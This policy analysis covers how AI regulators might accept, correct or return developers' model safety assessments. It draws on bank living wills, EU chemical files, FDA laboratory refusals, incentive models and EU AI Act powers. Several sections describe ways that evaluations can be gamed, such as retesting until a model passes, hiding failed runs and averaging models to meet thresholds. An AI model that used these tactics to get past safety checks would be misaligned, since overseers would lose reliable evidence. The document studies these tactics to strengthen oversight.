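Rejecting the whole assessment makes sense when a fault undermines all of it, such as when the evaluator tested a different version of the model or invented some of the logs. Carelessness is harder to judge. When material errors in Wells Fargo's living will reduced regulators' confidence in the bank's preparations, the regulators required it to show that it had a process for checking the accuracy of its submissions, because correcting the known errors would not have revealed how many others there were.

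### An order for the 0-of-10 case

Suppose that customers will get 100 million tokens per attempt and that the hired firm used 10 million. The order might read:

1. The regulator returns the conclusion that the model poses a low cyber risk. It accepts the ten failures as a valid result at 10 million tokens.
2. The fault is that customers will have ten times the tested budget. The report contains no evidence about what the model can do with it.
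3. The developer must commission 30 new attempts on the same network at 100 million tokens each. Before the first attempt, it must send the regulator the prompts, tools, scoring rule and grounds for discarding a run. It must then submit the logs of every attempt, including discarded ones, and write a new conclusion.
4. The developer has 20 business days. The regulator will reply within ten business days of receiving the complete results.
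5. The same firm may run the test, because nothing suggests that it misreported the first one. A second evaluator, approved by the regulator, will check the settings and a sample of the logs.
6. The developer may not release the model until the regulator has accepted the new conclusion. Staff may use it only for testing, on an isolated network.
7. If the model completes the attack in any attempt, the developer must explain what would prevent customers from doing the same. If the new submission does not deal with the fault, the regulator will decide on the evidence it has.

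If the model failed all 30 attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate would be about 10%, compared with 26% after ten failures in ten attempts. The test could use up to 3 billion tokens, which the developer could avoid by limiting customers to the tested budget.

The order does not guarantee acceptance after 30 failures, because all of them would be on the same network. If the regulator already doubts that one network is enough, it should ask for a second now rather than in another round.

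### The banks' living wills

The banks had already been through several rounds of review when the regulators returned the five plans. According to the Federal Reserve, the first plans arrived in July 2012, and the regulators issued guidance on the gaps in those plans in April 2013. After reviewing the second round, the FDIC decided that the plans of 11 companies were not credible. The Federal Reserve did not make the same finding, and the law requires both agencies to agree before they can impose penalties. The companies received letters in August 2014 telling them what to improve, and submitted new plans in July 2015.

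On 13 April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC jointly found that the resolution plans of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) gives 1 October as the deadline for fixing them. Only the FDIC found Goldman Sachs's plan not credible, and only the Federal Reserve found Morgan Stanley's not credible, so those two banks had until July 2017 to address the weaknesses. If an AI law required two agencies to agree before returning an assessment, a similar disagreement could leave a faulty one in use.

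The five banks stayed in business while they revised their returned submissions. The regulators could restrict a bank that missed the deadline or submitted inadequate fixes. A deficiency counted as unresolved until at least one regulator found that the bank had fixed it, so the order still applied if no regulator had read the bank's reply.

In December 2016, regulators passed the resolution plans that four banks had submitted in October. Wells Fargo had fixed only one of the three deficiencies in its plan, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations on October resolution plan submissions* (2016). American Banker's *Wells Flunks Second Living Wills Test; Growth Restricted* reports that the regulators found little more than a few sentences of aspirational guidance in much of the bank's plan for simplifying its legal structure.

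The regulators barred Wells Fargo from establishing international bank entities or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries, and gave it until 31 March 2017 to submit a revised plan. If that plan also failed, they would cap the bank's non-bank and broker-dealer assets at their September 2016 level. If the deficiencies remained after two years, they could make it sell parts of the business. The bank submitted its revised plan in March, and the regulators lifted the restrictions on 24 April 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce Wells Fargo has remediated resolution plan deficiencies* (2017).

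All five banks satisfied the regulators within about a year of the joint finding. Specific demands and the threat of penalties probably helped, though the banks had also had years of guidance by then. Whether the plans would work is unknown, since none of the five has had to use one. This timetable would be too slow for AI, because a developer could replace a model before regulators had reviewed its revised assessment.

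### Chemical safety files in the EU

Under REACH, companies that make or import chemicals in the EU must register them with safety data. ECHA examines some of the files more closely in compliance checks and asks for whatever is missing. A request alone does not take the chemical off the market.

Most of the files ECHA checked were deficient. In 2016 it carried out 183 new checks and made 168 requests for more information, according to Citeline's *ECHA Report* (2017). In 2017 it checked 222 files and asked for more information in 151 cases, or 68%, according to the Food Packaging Forum. Since 2008, the missing information had mostly concerned harm to unborn children, genetic damage, reproduction and long-term effects on aquatic life.

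These shares don't describe all registered chemicals, because the 2017 checks mostly covered substances of potential concern. The European Commission's *Chemicals* (2019) says a third of all files did not fully comply. At the time, ECHA had to check at least 5% of files in each tonnage band, and the Commission proposed raising the minimum to 20%.

ECHA has since checked many more files, but the problem has persisted. CIRS Group's *ECHA Releases Five-Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* reports that ECHA evaluated more than 10,000 files from 2021 to 2025 and issued 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 further items. Many files were still substantially deficient, and follow-up work had built up a backlog. But an earlier Food Packaging Forum report found that most companies supplied compliant information once ECHA had asked for it.

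By returning assessments, ECHA obtained data that companies should have included in the first place, often while the chemicals remained on sale. An AI regulator would have far fewer files and could check every one. But if developers could sell their models while answering the regulator's questions, they too would have little reason to submit complete evidence at the start.

### Laboratory data the FDA refused

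The FDA recently refused medical device data because of problems at the laboratories that did the testing. In September 2024, it sent warning letters to two Chinese laboratories, Mid-Link Technology Testing in Tianjin and the Sanitation & Environmental Technology Institute of Soochow University in Suzhou, which tested devices for manufacturers seeking permission to sell them in the US. The FDA cited laboratory oversight failures and animal care violations that cast doubt on the data.

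The FDA wrote to Mid-Link again on 30 December 2024. On 26 February 2025, after finding copied, falsified or otherwise invalid results, it told Mid-Link that it would reject all data from the laboratory's studies until the laboratory had adequately addressed the problems (Mezher, 2025, *FDA admonishes Chinese device testing lab for falsified studies, copied data*). FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Notification Warns of Continued Data Integrity Concerns* quotes examples from the letter: tests of whether materials killed cells had given identical or nearly identical results on different dates, and different groups of guinea pigs had identical sets of body weights. By May 2025, the FDA was also refusing the Suzhou laboratory's data, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Device Center Rejects Data From Two Facilities in China* (2025).

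The refusal covered every study by the two laboratories, including any done properly. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) points out that the decision on Mid-Link affected every applicant that had used the laboratory, as well as Mid-Link. In its bulletin *Notification of Data Integrity*, the FDA says it had been unable to authorise devices that depended on unreliable outside data. Unlike the banks or the chemical companies, the device manufacturers could not sell the new product while they waited.

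Lachman Consultants' *Two Chinese Testing Labs Come Under Serious FDA Scrutiny* (2025) reports that the FDA has previously required companies either to repeat questionable studies at a different research organisation or to justify the reliability of the results. Justifying the existing results matters if repeating a study would be slow or would harm more animals.

An AI regulator that found invented logs in one evaluation should likewise look at the evaluator's other work. If it refused all of that work, several developers might need a new evaluator at once, and there are few to choose from. It would be excessive to do so for an isolated mistake such as the small token budget, unless the evaluator had repeated it for other developers.

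### Endless rounds, vague reasons and undeclared bans

A regulator may return an assessment more than once, because reviewers notice something they missed the first time or the developer's new work introduces new errors. To limit repeat returns, the first order should list every serious fault the regulator knows about. A later order should cover only those faults, the new work, or new evidence of danger.

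After two rounds of reconsideration, say, the regulator should have to make a final decision. It could accept a narrower claim, correct the assessment, or reject it and refuse the release. Reaching the limit should not count as acceptance, because otherwise a developer could get its assessment accepted by sending poor answers twice.

Vague reasons make extra rounds of review more likely. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since an order might reveal how to attack a network or get around a safeguard, but the developer should get the full reasons even if the public gets an edited version. The bank regulators handled a similar problem by publishing JPMorgan's letter with figures and names blacked out, and requiring the bank to explain publicly what it had done about the deficiencies.

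An order may also be clear but impossible to satisfy. Under the strict rule that Barnett and Thiergart propose, for instance, a regulator could return an assessment because the developer had not justified an assumption that nobody yet knows how to justify.

Barnett and Thiergart could reply that the developer should bear the burden of proof, and that a model nobody can show to be safe should not go ahead. They may be right, but the regulator should then refuse permission openly and defend the refusal, because a developer can challenge a ban more easily than a series of requests for more information. A return order should therefore state what evidence would settle the question. If the regulator misses its own deadline, the developer should be able to demand a final decision, but the missed deadline should not automatically permit release.

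### Testing until the model passes

Returning an assessment gives the developer another chance to pass, even if the model is dangerous. Suppose a dangerous model passes a test by luck 10% of the time. The chance that it passes at least once in five independent tests is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

The imagined network test has this weakness if the model completes the attack about 21% of the time, because it then has a 10% chance of failing ten times in a row. If the developer ran five series of ten attempts, the model would succeed about ten times on average, but the developer might still have one series with no successes to submit.

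The 41% figure assumes that the tests are independent. If every series uses the same network and prompts, the results may be correlated, which would lower the chance of a lucky pass, though not below 10%. A developer that changes the prompts or the network each time until the model fails could raise that chance above 41%.

Regulators can create the opposite error by returning an assessment each time the model passes. If the test wrongly flags an acceptable model 10% of the time, the model has the same 41% chance of failing at least once in five tests.

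Registering the test in advance makes selective reporting harder. Before the first attempt, the developer would send the regulator the planned number of attempts, the token budget, the scoring rule, and the grounds for discarding a run. The regulator could keep these details confidential. The developer might still try out tests in private and register only one that it expects the model to pass, so the evaluator should hold back some tasks until the official test begins.

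The developer should also report every attempt, including those from earlier rounds. A reviewer who saw all five series would find roughly ten successes in 50 attempts and would not mistake the one series without a success for evidence of safety. If the attempts are independent, this model has about a one in 100,000 chance of failing all 50. The reviewer could check that nothing is missing by comparing the logs with the developer's computing records.

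A regulator can reduce the chance of a lucky pass by limiting the number of tests. With two tests, that chance is 19%. A regulator that wants to allow five could make each one stricter. If each test had 17 attempts instead of ten, and the model failed the test if it succeeded on any attempt, the model that succeeds 21% of the time would have slightly less than a 10% chance of passing at least one of the five.

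A developer may have a good reason to repeat a test, such as a network failure or a new safeguard. It should explain the reason before the rerun and keep the old result in the file. If it has retrained the model, it should label the new result as coming from a new version, and the regulator should ask whether the training made the model safer or only better at passing that test.

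## How to choose between accepting, correcting and returning

Whether a regulator should accept, correct or return an assessment depends on how likely the assessment is to be wrong, how much harm an error would do, and whether the regulator or the developer is better able to fix it. The regulator will rarely know any of these exactly, but rough estimates can show which matters most to the decision. Developers will also adapt to the regulator's habits, so each choice affects the quality of later assessments.

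### A small cost model

The formulas below are a simple illustration with invented numbers and do not come from a published source. They cover an assessment that concludes a model is safe. Let q be the chance that this conclusion is wrong, and let L be the loss if people rely on it and use a dangerous model.

Correcting the assessment costs C in staff time and computing. The regulator's review fixes a wrong conclusion with probability R and preserves a right one with probability S. If it overturns a right conclusion, customers lose a safe model, which costs W. Returning the assessment costs D, for the developer's new tests and the delay, and the developer fixes a wrong conclusion with probability F. The expected costs are:

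Accept: qL

Correct: C + q(1 − R)L + (1 − q)(1 − S)W

Return: D + q(1 − F)L

Suppose L is 1,000, W is 100, C is 20 and D is 40, in any unit of money. Suppose also that the regulator fixes 70% of wrong conclusions and preserves 95% of right ones, while the developer fixes 80% of wrong ones because it knows its model better. Accepting then costs 1,000q, correcting costs 25 + 295q, and returning costs 40 + 200q.

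| Chance that "safe" is wrong (q) | Accept | Correct | Return | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 20 | 31 | 44 | Accept |
| 0.034 | 34 | 35 | 47 | Accept, narrowly |
| 0.066 | 66 | 44 | 53 | Correct |
| 0.25 | 250 | 99 | 90 | Return |

Accepting has the lowest expected loss when q, the probability that the assessment is wrong, is below about 0.035. Correcting is best between there and about 0.158, and returning is best above that. Close to a threshold, the wrong choice adds little to the expected loss. But when the assessment has a one in four chance of being wrong, accepting it has more than twice the expected loss of either correcting or returning it.

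The thresholds depend heavily on the size of the loss, L. If L is 10,000 instead of 1,000, they fall to about 0.004 and 0.015. Two officials who agree on the evidence could therefore choose differently because one thinks an accident would be ten times worse.

Returning also makes sense only if the developer is better than the regulator at fixing mistakes. If the developer fixed 75% of wrong conclusions instead of 80%, returning would be the best option only when q was above 0.33. At 70%, it would never be the best option. F should account for the chance that a dangerous model passes the repeat test by luck, so a developer that can keep testing until its model passes has a low F.

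Accepting an assessment with a condition can be better than correcting it. Suppose that limiting customers to the tested computing budget halves the loss but takes away usefulness worth 10 to them. The total expected loss from accepting with this limit is then 10 + 500q, which is lower than for any of the three original options when q is between 0.02 and about 0.073.

### If the model stays in use during a return

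The formula for returning assumes that nobody uses the model until the developer has finished. If the model is already on sale and stays there, some of the harm may happen first. Let h be the share of the loss that would occur during the wait:

Return with the model in use: D + q[h + (1 − h)(1 − F)]L

If h is 0.2, this comes to 40 + 360q. Correcting then gives the lower figure at every value of q, assuming the regulator can do it quickly.

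But D should also fall, because customers no longer have to wait. If waiting accounted for 30 of the 40, returning would cost 10 + 360q. It would be cheapest when q was between about 0.016 and 0.23, and correcting would be cheapest above that. This reverses the order of the two options. When the model stays on sale, returning the assessment suits mild doubts, and correcting it, which is faster, suits serious ones.

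With these numbers, a regulator that can suspend the model during a return should do so only if q is above about 0.19. Correcting would then never be the best option.

### Estimating the chance of error

Bayes' rule gives q from the test's error rates and the share of submitted models that are dangerous. Suppose that 10% are dangerous, and that the test passes 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones:

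q = (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 0.034

The regulator should accept the assessment, but only by a small margin. If a more lenient test passed 60% of dangerous models, q would be about 0.066 and the regulator should correct the assessment. The developer's report might look the same in both cases, since the model passed.

The chance that a test of ten attempts at a simulated network attack misses a dangerous model depends on how often the model can complete the attack. A dangerous model that succeeds in 11% of attempts has about a 30% chance of failing all ten, while one that succeeds in 5% has about a 60% chance. The regulator therefore has to decide how capable a model must be to count as dangerous before it can say how good the test is.

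Suppose the small-budget test in the imagined case passes 90% of the models that would be dangerous at the customers' full budget. Then q is about 0.095, barely below the 10% the regulator started with. The expected loss would be about 53 for correcting, 59 for returning and 95 for accepting.

That calculation assumes the regulator can rerun the test. If it has only the document, it might fix 30% of wrong conclusions instead of 70%. Correcting would then cost about 91, so the regulator should return the assessment. Access to the model can change the decision even when the fault and the evidence are the same.

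The least reliable number here is the estimate that 10% of submitted models are dangerous. Too few advanced models exist for anyone to measure the share, and experts disagree about it. With the stricter test, the regulator should stop accepting once it thinks that slightly more than 10.4% of submitted models are dangerous. Because that threshold is so close to the estimate, the regulator should try a range of estimates. If the same option is best across the range, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. Otherwise, the regulator can at least tell the developer which assumption its decision depended on.

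### Who submits a model

A regulator's own rules also affect the share of dangerous products among those it sees. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a drug company that knows whether its drug works. In the example, a trial costs $10 million, and the regulator approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug expects to lose $5 million on a trial, so it doesn't run one. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective, even though the test is as accurate as before. If the false approval rate were cut to 0.5%, the company would again expect to lose money on the trial.

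To deter companies that know their product is bad, the cost of seeking approval must be at least the value of approval multiplied by the chance that a bad product is approved. If a trial costs $10 million and a bad product has a 5% chance of approval, the cost deters these companies only if approval is worth no more than $200 million.

AI evaluations cost far too little to deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous. If a release were worth $1 billion and dangerous models passed 30% of the time, an assessment would have to cost at least $300 million to deter such a developer. Correcting assessments without charge makes it even cheaper to submit a dangerous model, while returning them at least delays the developer. The case for returning assessments, or charging to correct them, is therefore stronger for a very profitable model than the cost formulas imply.

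The analogy has two weaknesses. Developers often don't know whether their model is dangerous, and a law could require them to submit every large model, profitable or not. Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) partly address the first in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, where they study a firm that has only beliefs about whether its product is good. The regulator sets a threshold for the evidence, taking into account both bad products approved and good ones rejected. They find a critical threshold that the regulator can compute, and show that the regulator's errors change in a predictable direction on either side of it. They checked the model against public data on drug approvals.

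### Developers that choose their evidence

A developer may also report only its best results. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) studies a firm that can hide failed trials but cannot invent successful ones. The firm keeps running trials as long as another success is worth the cost. The number of successes it reports therefore depends on the cost of testing and the firm's gain from approval, as well as the quality of the product.

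In Malladi's model, if the regulator sets a fixed pass mark, a firm with a good product may not apply because its trials are expensive, while a firm with a bad product and cheap trials can repeat them until it has enough successes to pass, and leave out the failures. Malladi finds that the regulator usually does better by allowing a wider release when the evidence is stronger.

The regulator in Malladi's model wants to limit the worst criticism it could face once everyone knows how good the product was. Suppose a new product could be up to 40 units worse than the existing one or up to 60 units better. The regulator risks an error of 40 if it fully approves the product and 60 if it refuses. If it opens 60% of the market instead, its error cannot exceed 24 either way (60% of 40 or 40% of 60). This is an argument for accepting an assessment for a limited release, even if the regulator will learn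 nothing new in the meantime.

For AI, the argument holds if harm grows in proportion to the size of the release, as it might with bad medical advice. It fails if a single customer could use the model to cause a disaster, because opening 60% of the market would then carry nearly all the risk of a full release.

Fear of blame can also distort the choice. Malladi quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official, whose team was ready to recommend approving a new type of insulin after four months. His supervisor refused because people would say the agency had rushed if anything went wrong later. An AI regulator with the same worry might return an assessment that it has no good reason to doubt. Requiring the regulator to give specific reasons for every return would make this harder.

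### Evidence that accumulates over several rounds

Each time a regulator returns an assessment, a dangerous model gets another chance to pass. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows how to set rewards so that a firm with a bad product cannot expect to profit, even if it chooses when to stop testing. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, and this score must not grow on average if the product is bad.

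The network test can supply an example. Suppose the regulator regards a model as dangerous if it completes the attack in at least 21% of attempts. The score starts at 1. Each failed attack multiplies it by 1.24, and each completed attack multiplies it by 0.095. For a model that succeeds exactly 21% of the time, the average multiplier is 1:

0.79 × 1.24 + 0.21 × 0.095 ≈ 1

A more capable model has an average below 1. The chance that a dangerous model's score ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, however many attempts the developer makes, by Ville's inequality. With five separate tests at that error rate, the chance that a dangerous model passes at least one would be 41%.

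A model that never completes the attack reaches 10 after 11 attempts. One completed attack cancels out about 11 failed ones, so a safe model can still reach 10 after a fluke, but a dangerous model will probably complete the attack too often to get there.

The regulator could also widen the release in stages. In the framework of Chugg and colleagues, the regulator sets several evidence levels in advance and attaches a reward to each. When each reward is divided by its evidence level, the results must add up to no more than the developer's initial cost. A developer that spent $10 million on testing could earn a release worth $50 million when its evidence score reached 10, and a further $250 million when it reached 50. A developer with a dangerous model would expect to earn at most $5 million from each stage, or $10 million in total, so it could not expect to profit.

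The score is valid only if it includes every attempt, so the developer must not be able to hide completed attacks. Chugg and colleagues also assume that the product stays the same throughout, so the score should go back to 1 if the developer retrains the model between rounds. The firm in their model pays once, at the start, whereas a real developer pays for every new round.

### Rewarding careful first assessments

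A regulator that reliably corrects bad assessments may get more of them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) finds a similar effect between a company that develops a general-purpose model and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each can spend money to make the product safer, and they share the revenue.

Suppose two companies split equally the revenue of 4 that each extra unit of safety brings in, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds one unit, for a total of 2. If a regulator then makes only the second company responsible for ensuring a total of at least 1.8, the first company can add nothing, because the second will have to reach 1.8 by itself and will still make a small profit. The product ends up less safe than without the rule, and the first company's profit rises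 from 3 to 3.6.

In a numerical example by Laufer and colleagues, a weak rule that applied only to the adapting companies reduced safety in two of three uses. Setting a minimum for the first developer as well prevented this. Their model doesn't include a reviewer who corrects documents, but the incentive is similar because a developer has less reason to do the work itself if it knows the regulator will bring any assessment up to standard. A regulator that corrects assessments should therefore set a minimum standard for what it will review and return anything below it.

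A regulator can also reward developers for careful work, but it first has to recognise that work. *Washed Out by the Crowd?* (Ye, 2026) examines this problem inside organisations. An analyst writes a report and reviewers may change it. The organisation cannot see how much effort the analyst made, so it has to base any bonus on the record that remains after the review.

Ye uses the same two probabilities as the cost formulas: S, the chance that review preserves a right answer, and R, the chance that it fixes a wrong one. Let Δ be the amount by which careful work raises the chance that the first report is right. Careful work then raises two other chances:

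Final report is correct: Δ(S − R)

First report survives unchanged: Δ(S + R − 1)

Suppose a careful analyst is right 90% of the time and a careless one 70%, so Δ is 0.2. With S at 0.95 and R at 0.7, the final report is correct 92.5% of the time after careful work and 87.5% after careless work, a difference of 0.05. The first report stays unchanged 88.5% of the time after careful work and 75.5% after careless work, a difference of 0.13.

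Good reviewers make the final report almost as accurate after careless work as after careful work, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how carefully the analyst worked. But because they catch most mistakes, a first report that they don't correct was probably right. To make careful work worthwhile for the analyst, a bonus for a correct final report would have to be 2.6 times as large as a bonus for a first report that needed no correction.

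If both differences are positive and the regulator fixes at least half of wrong conclusions (R ≥ 1/2), survival, meaning that an assessment passes review without correction, is the better basis for a reward. Such a regulator should therefore reward developers whose assessments needed no correction, perhaps with a faster review next time. A regulator that fixes only 30% of wrong conclusions misses most mistakes, so survival becomes the weaker sign.

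In Ye's numerical example, adding reviewers reduces the effect of careful work on the final report's accuracy and increases its effect on the chance that the first and last reports agree. Each reviewer sees only the previous report and one new piece of evidence. Careful work makes the first report 10 percentage points more likely to be right. After one reviewer, it raises the final report's accuracy by 5.7 points and the chance of agreement by 1.8. After five, the increases are 1.6 and 3.9 points.

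Ye's paper is a preliminary draft about organisations, and Ye assumes that the analyst does not deliberately misreport. That matters a great deal here because a developer that left out its token budget would make the fault harder to find, and might then earn the reward for an assessment that needed no correction. Ye also takes the reviewers' effort as given, but an overworked regulator might leave mistakes in place to save time.

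Occasional thorough retests would reduce both problems. If the regulator learns the truth and has kept the original assessment, it can reward the developer directly for being right. Careful work raises the chance of being right by the full 0.2, more than it raises either of the other measures. Choosing assessments for retesting at random would also give developers a reason to be careful even when they expect an ordinary review to miss their mistakes.

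### Money staked on safety claims

Regulators can also discourage weak assessments by making developers risk money on their claims. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, propose that AI providers pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence whose value depends on later test evidence. The regulator sets the terms so that a provider whose model breaks the rules expects to lose money and stays out of the market.

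One experiment applied a licensing scheme to two image classifiers that distinguish land birds from water birds. One classifier relied partly on the background of the photograph, which the rule prohibited. Each provider paid an entry fee of 15 for a licence worth up to 250. As evidence accumulated, the compliant classifier's licence reached the maximum value, while the provider of the other classifier could not recover its fee.

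The deposit for an advanced AI model would have to be very large. Suppose a release is worth $1 billion, an assessment costs $10 million, and dangerous models pass 30% of the time. The regulator later detects half of the dangerous models that passed, and keeps the developer's deposit in those cases. A developer that knew its model was dangerous would expect to profit unless the deposit was more than about $1.9 billion. Small companies could not afford that, even if their models were safe.

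Singh and colleagues also prove that such a scheme can keep out exactly the right providers only if any random mixture of rule-breaking models also breaks the rules. Checklists usually fail this condition. Suppose a model must block more than 85% of harmful requests about biology and more than 85% of those about hacking. One model blocks 95% of the first kind and 80% of the second, and another does the reverse. Both break the rule, but a provider that sends each request to one of them at random blocks 87.5% of both kinds and passes. An attacker who keeps trying will soon reach the model that is weaker against that kind of request.

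A regulator could write a stricter rule to exclude assessments that average results across different models, but the rule would also exclude some compliant providers. If the regulator can return assessments, it could instead require separate results for each model. If it has the raw data, it could make the correction itself by replacing the average with each model's results.

Stakes are easier to use for narrow promises. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the provider of an AI agent registers a promise and deposits collateral. The promise might be that the agent will send emails only to a certain address. A user who believes the agent has broken it files a challenge and posts a bond. If the agent's records prove the violation, the user receives a payment from the collateral.

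A regulator could use such a deposit to enforce a condition of acceptance, such as a limit on customers' token budgets, because it could check usage records to see whether the developer had complied. But logs can't be used to establish whether a model's overall risk is low. Payments are also limited to what the provider has deposited, so later claims have to wait if the money runs short.

A developer could also stake money on a probability, such as a 95% chance that its model will operate for a year without a serious incident. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study reports that affect the sender's income both through a payment for accuracy and through the approval a favourable report brings. They show that the approval rule that would be best for the regulator gives some senders a reason to exaggerate.

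The exaggeration is predictable, so the regulator can allow for it by setting a higher bar. Suppose it wants to approve models that have at least a 90% chance of operating safely, and the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error. If the maximum penalty is 400 times the value of approval, the bar should be 95%. A developer whose true estimate is 90% will be barely willing to claim 95%, and one with a lower estimate will not, because the expected penalty for exaggerating outweighs the value of approval. The regulator can then accept every claim at or above the bar without correcting each developer's figure.

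This works only if the maximum penalty is much larger than the value of approval. With the same quadratic rule and a 90% target, it has to be at least 100 times as large, or $100 billion for a release worth $1 billion. The regulator also can't settle the payment until it observes whether an incident occurred, which would be too late to help with a rare catastrophe.

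## The European Commission's powers under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand information about an advanced AI model, test the model, require changes and fine the developer. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Commission began by asking developers for information. The Act gives the Commission no express power to accept, correct or return a developer's safety assessment, although it can sometimes get a similar result by other means.

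### What a Model Report contains

Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice send their assessments to the Commission's AI Office as Model Reports. The chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out what a report must contain. It applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Developers must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation.

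The main part of the report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. It must state the safety margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The developer must also provide the results of all relevant evaluations, explain how the testers ran and scored them, and describe the model's protections and their limitations.

The developer must attach at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. The imagined model made ten attempts at the simulated network attack, so five samples would cover half of them. The samples might show that the model was still making progress when it ran out of tokens.

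The code also covers the fault in that test, because it requires elicitation to at least match what the relevant attackers could achieve and the conditions in which the developer expects people to use the model. A test run with a tenth of the customers' computing budget meets neither requirement. The developer must describe the elicitation in its report, so the AI Office should be able to find the fault there.

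The developer decides whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it has set in a separate safety framework. If the risk is too high, the developer must add protections and repeat the assessment before going ahead. This is much like a regulator returning an assessment, except that the developer is judging its own work.

### When the report is due

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time the developer puts the model on the EU market. The Office has no review period before release. The developer must complete its safety framework at least two weeks before release, but the framework describes the developer's general approach and need not contain the new model's test results.

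A developer can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer must then promptly send an interim report that gives its reasons for proceeding and describes any major changes to the wider risks. The interim report does not have to include evaluation results, so customers could use a model for three weeks before the AI Office sees any.

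The developer must update the report if it has reason to believe that the report's justification no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident, an increase in the computing budget or an improvement in evaluation methods. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, unless an exception applies, such as when a model's abilities and behaviour have not changed.

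### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

The developer must have qualified outside evaluators test the model, as well as its own staff. Under the code, these evaluators cannot depend on the developer financially, and it cannot control their conclusions. They must get adequate access, information and time, and Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra model. That alone does not show that OpenAI broke the code, because the 20 days are an example and other evaluators may have had longer.

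There are two exceptions:

- **The model is similar to one that counts as safe.** It must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different route to harm and know of no other reason to think the new model is materially riskier.
- **The developer cannot find a qualified evaluator.** It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

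The first exception can give legal weight to a report that the AI Office has not read. A model can count as safe if its developer completes its own assessment, finds the risks acceptable and sends the report to the AI Office, which only has to receive it. The developer must also have no other reasonable grounds to doubt the model's safety, but it may not know of any if its report missed a dangerous ability. It could then skip outside evaluation of a later model with similar scores.

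Once a model is on the market, the developer must give outside evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies for the same similarity exception. The developer normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. OpenAI had much more control over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which required OpenAI's approval.

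### What signing the code does

The code of practice is voluntary and not legally binding. Signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, the code fills the gap until European technical standards are ready, which often takes up to three years.

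Most developers of the most advanced models have signed the code of practice, according to the European Commission. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still meet the Act's requirements and show its compliance another way.

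### From a request for information to a fine

Under *Article 91* of the AI Act, the Commission can begin by requesting the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. In the imagined case, the Commission could ask for the token budget and the logs of all ten attempts.

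If a developer's answers are not enough to assess compliance, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. *Article 92* also allows the office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that supports it. The Commission can appoint experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

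The Commission can then ask the developer to act. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

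The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. Under Article 93, the developer can use the dialogue to offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request for measures. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* gives the maximum as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's other rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model, but it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

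A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. That might not deter it from releasing a model worth €1 billion, particularly if it expects to avoid detection. Losing access to the EU market could cost it more.

### How the powers compare with accepting, correcting and returning

The Act's enforcement steps correspond only loosely to the three decisions on an assessment.

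| Commission's step | Effect on the developer's assessment | Closest decision |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no action | The report stays as submitted, without approval | Accept, in practice only |
| Requests information | The developer must supply missing details | Return, in part |
| Evaluates the model | The Commission has its own result, and the report is unchanged | Correct, in part |
| Requests measures | The developer must change its conduct, its protections or the model's availability | None |
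| Imposes a fine | None directly | None |

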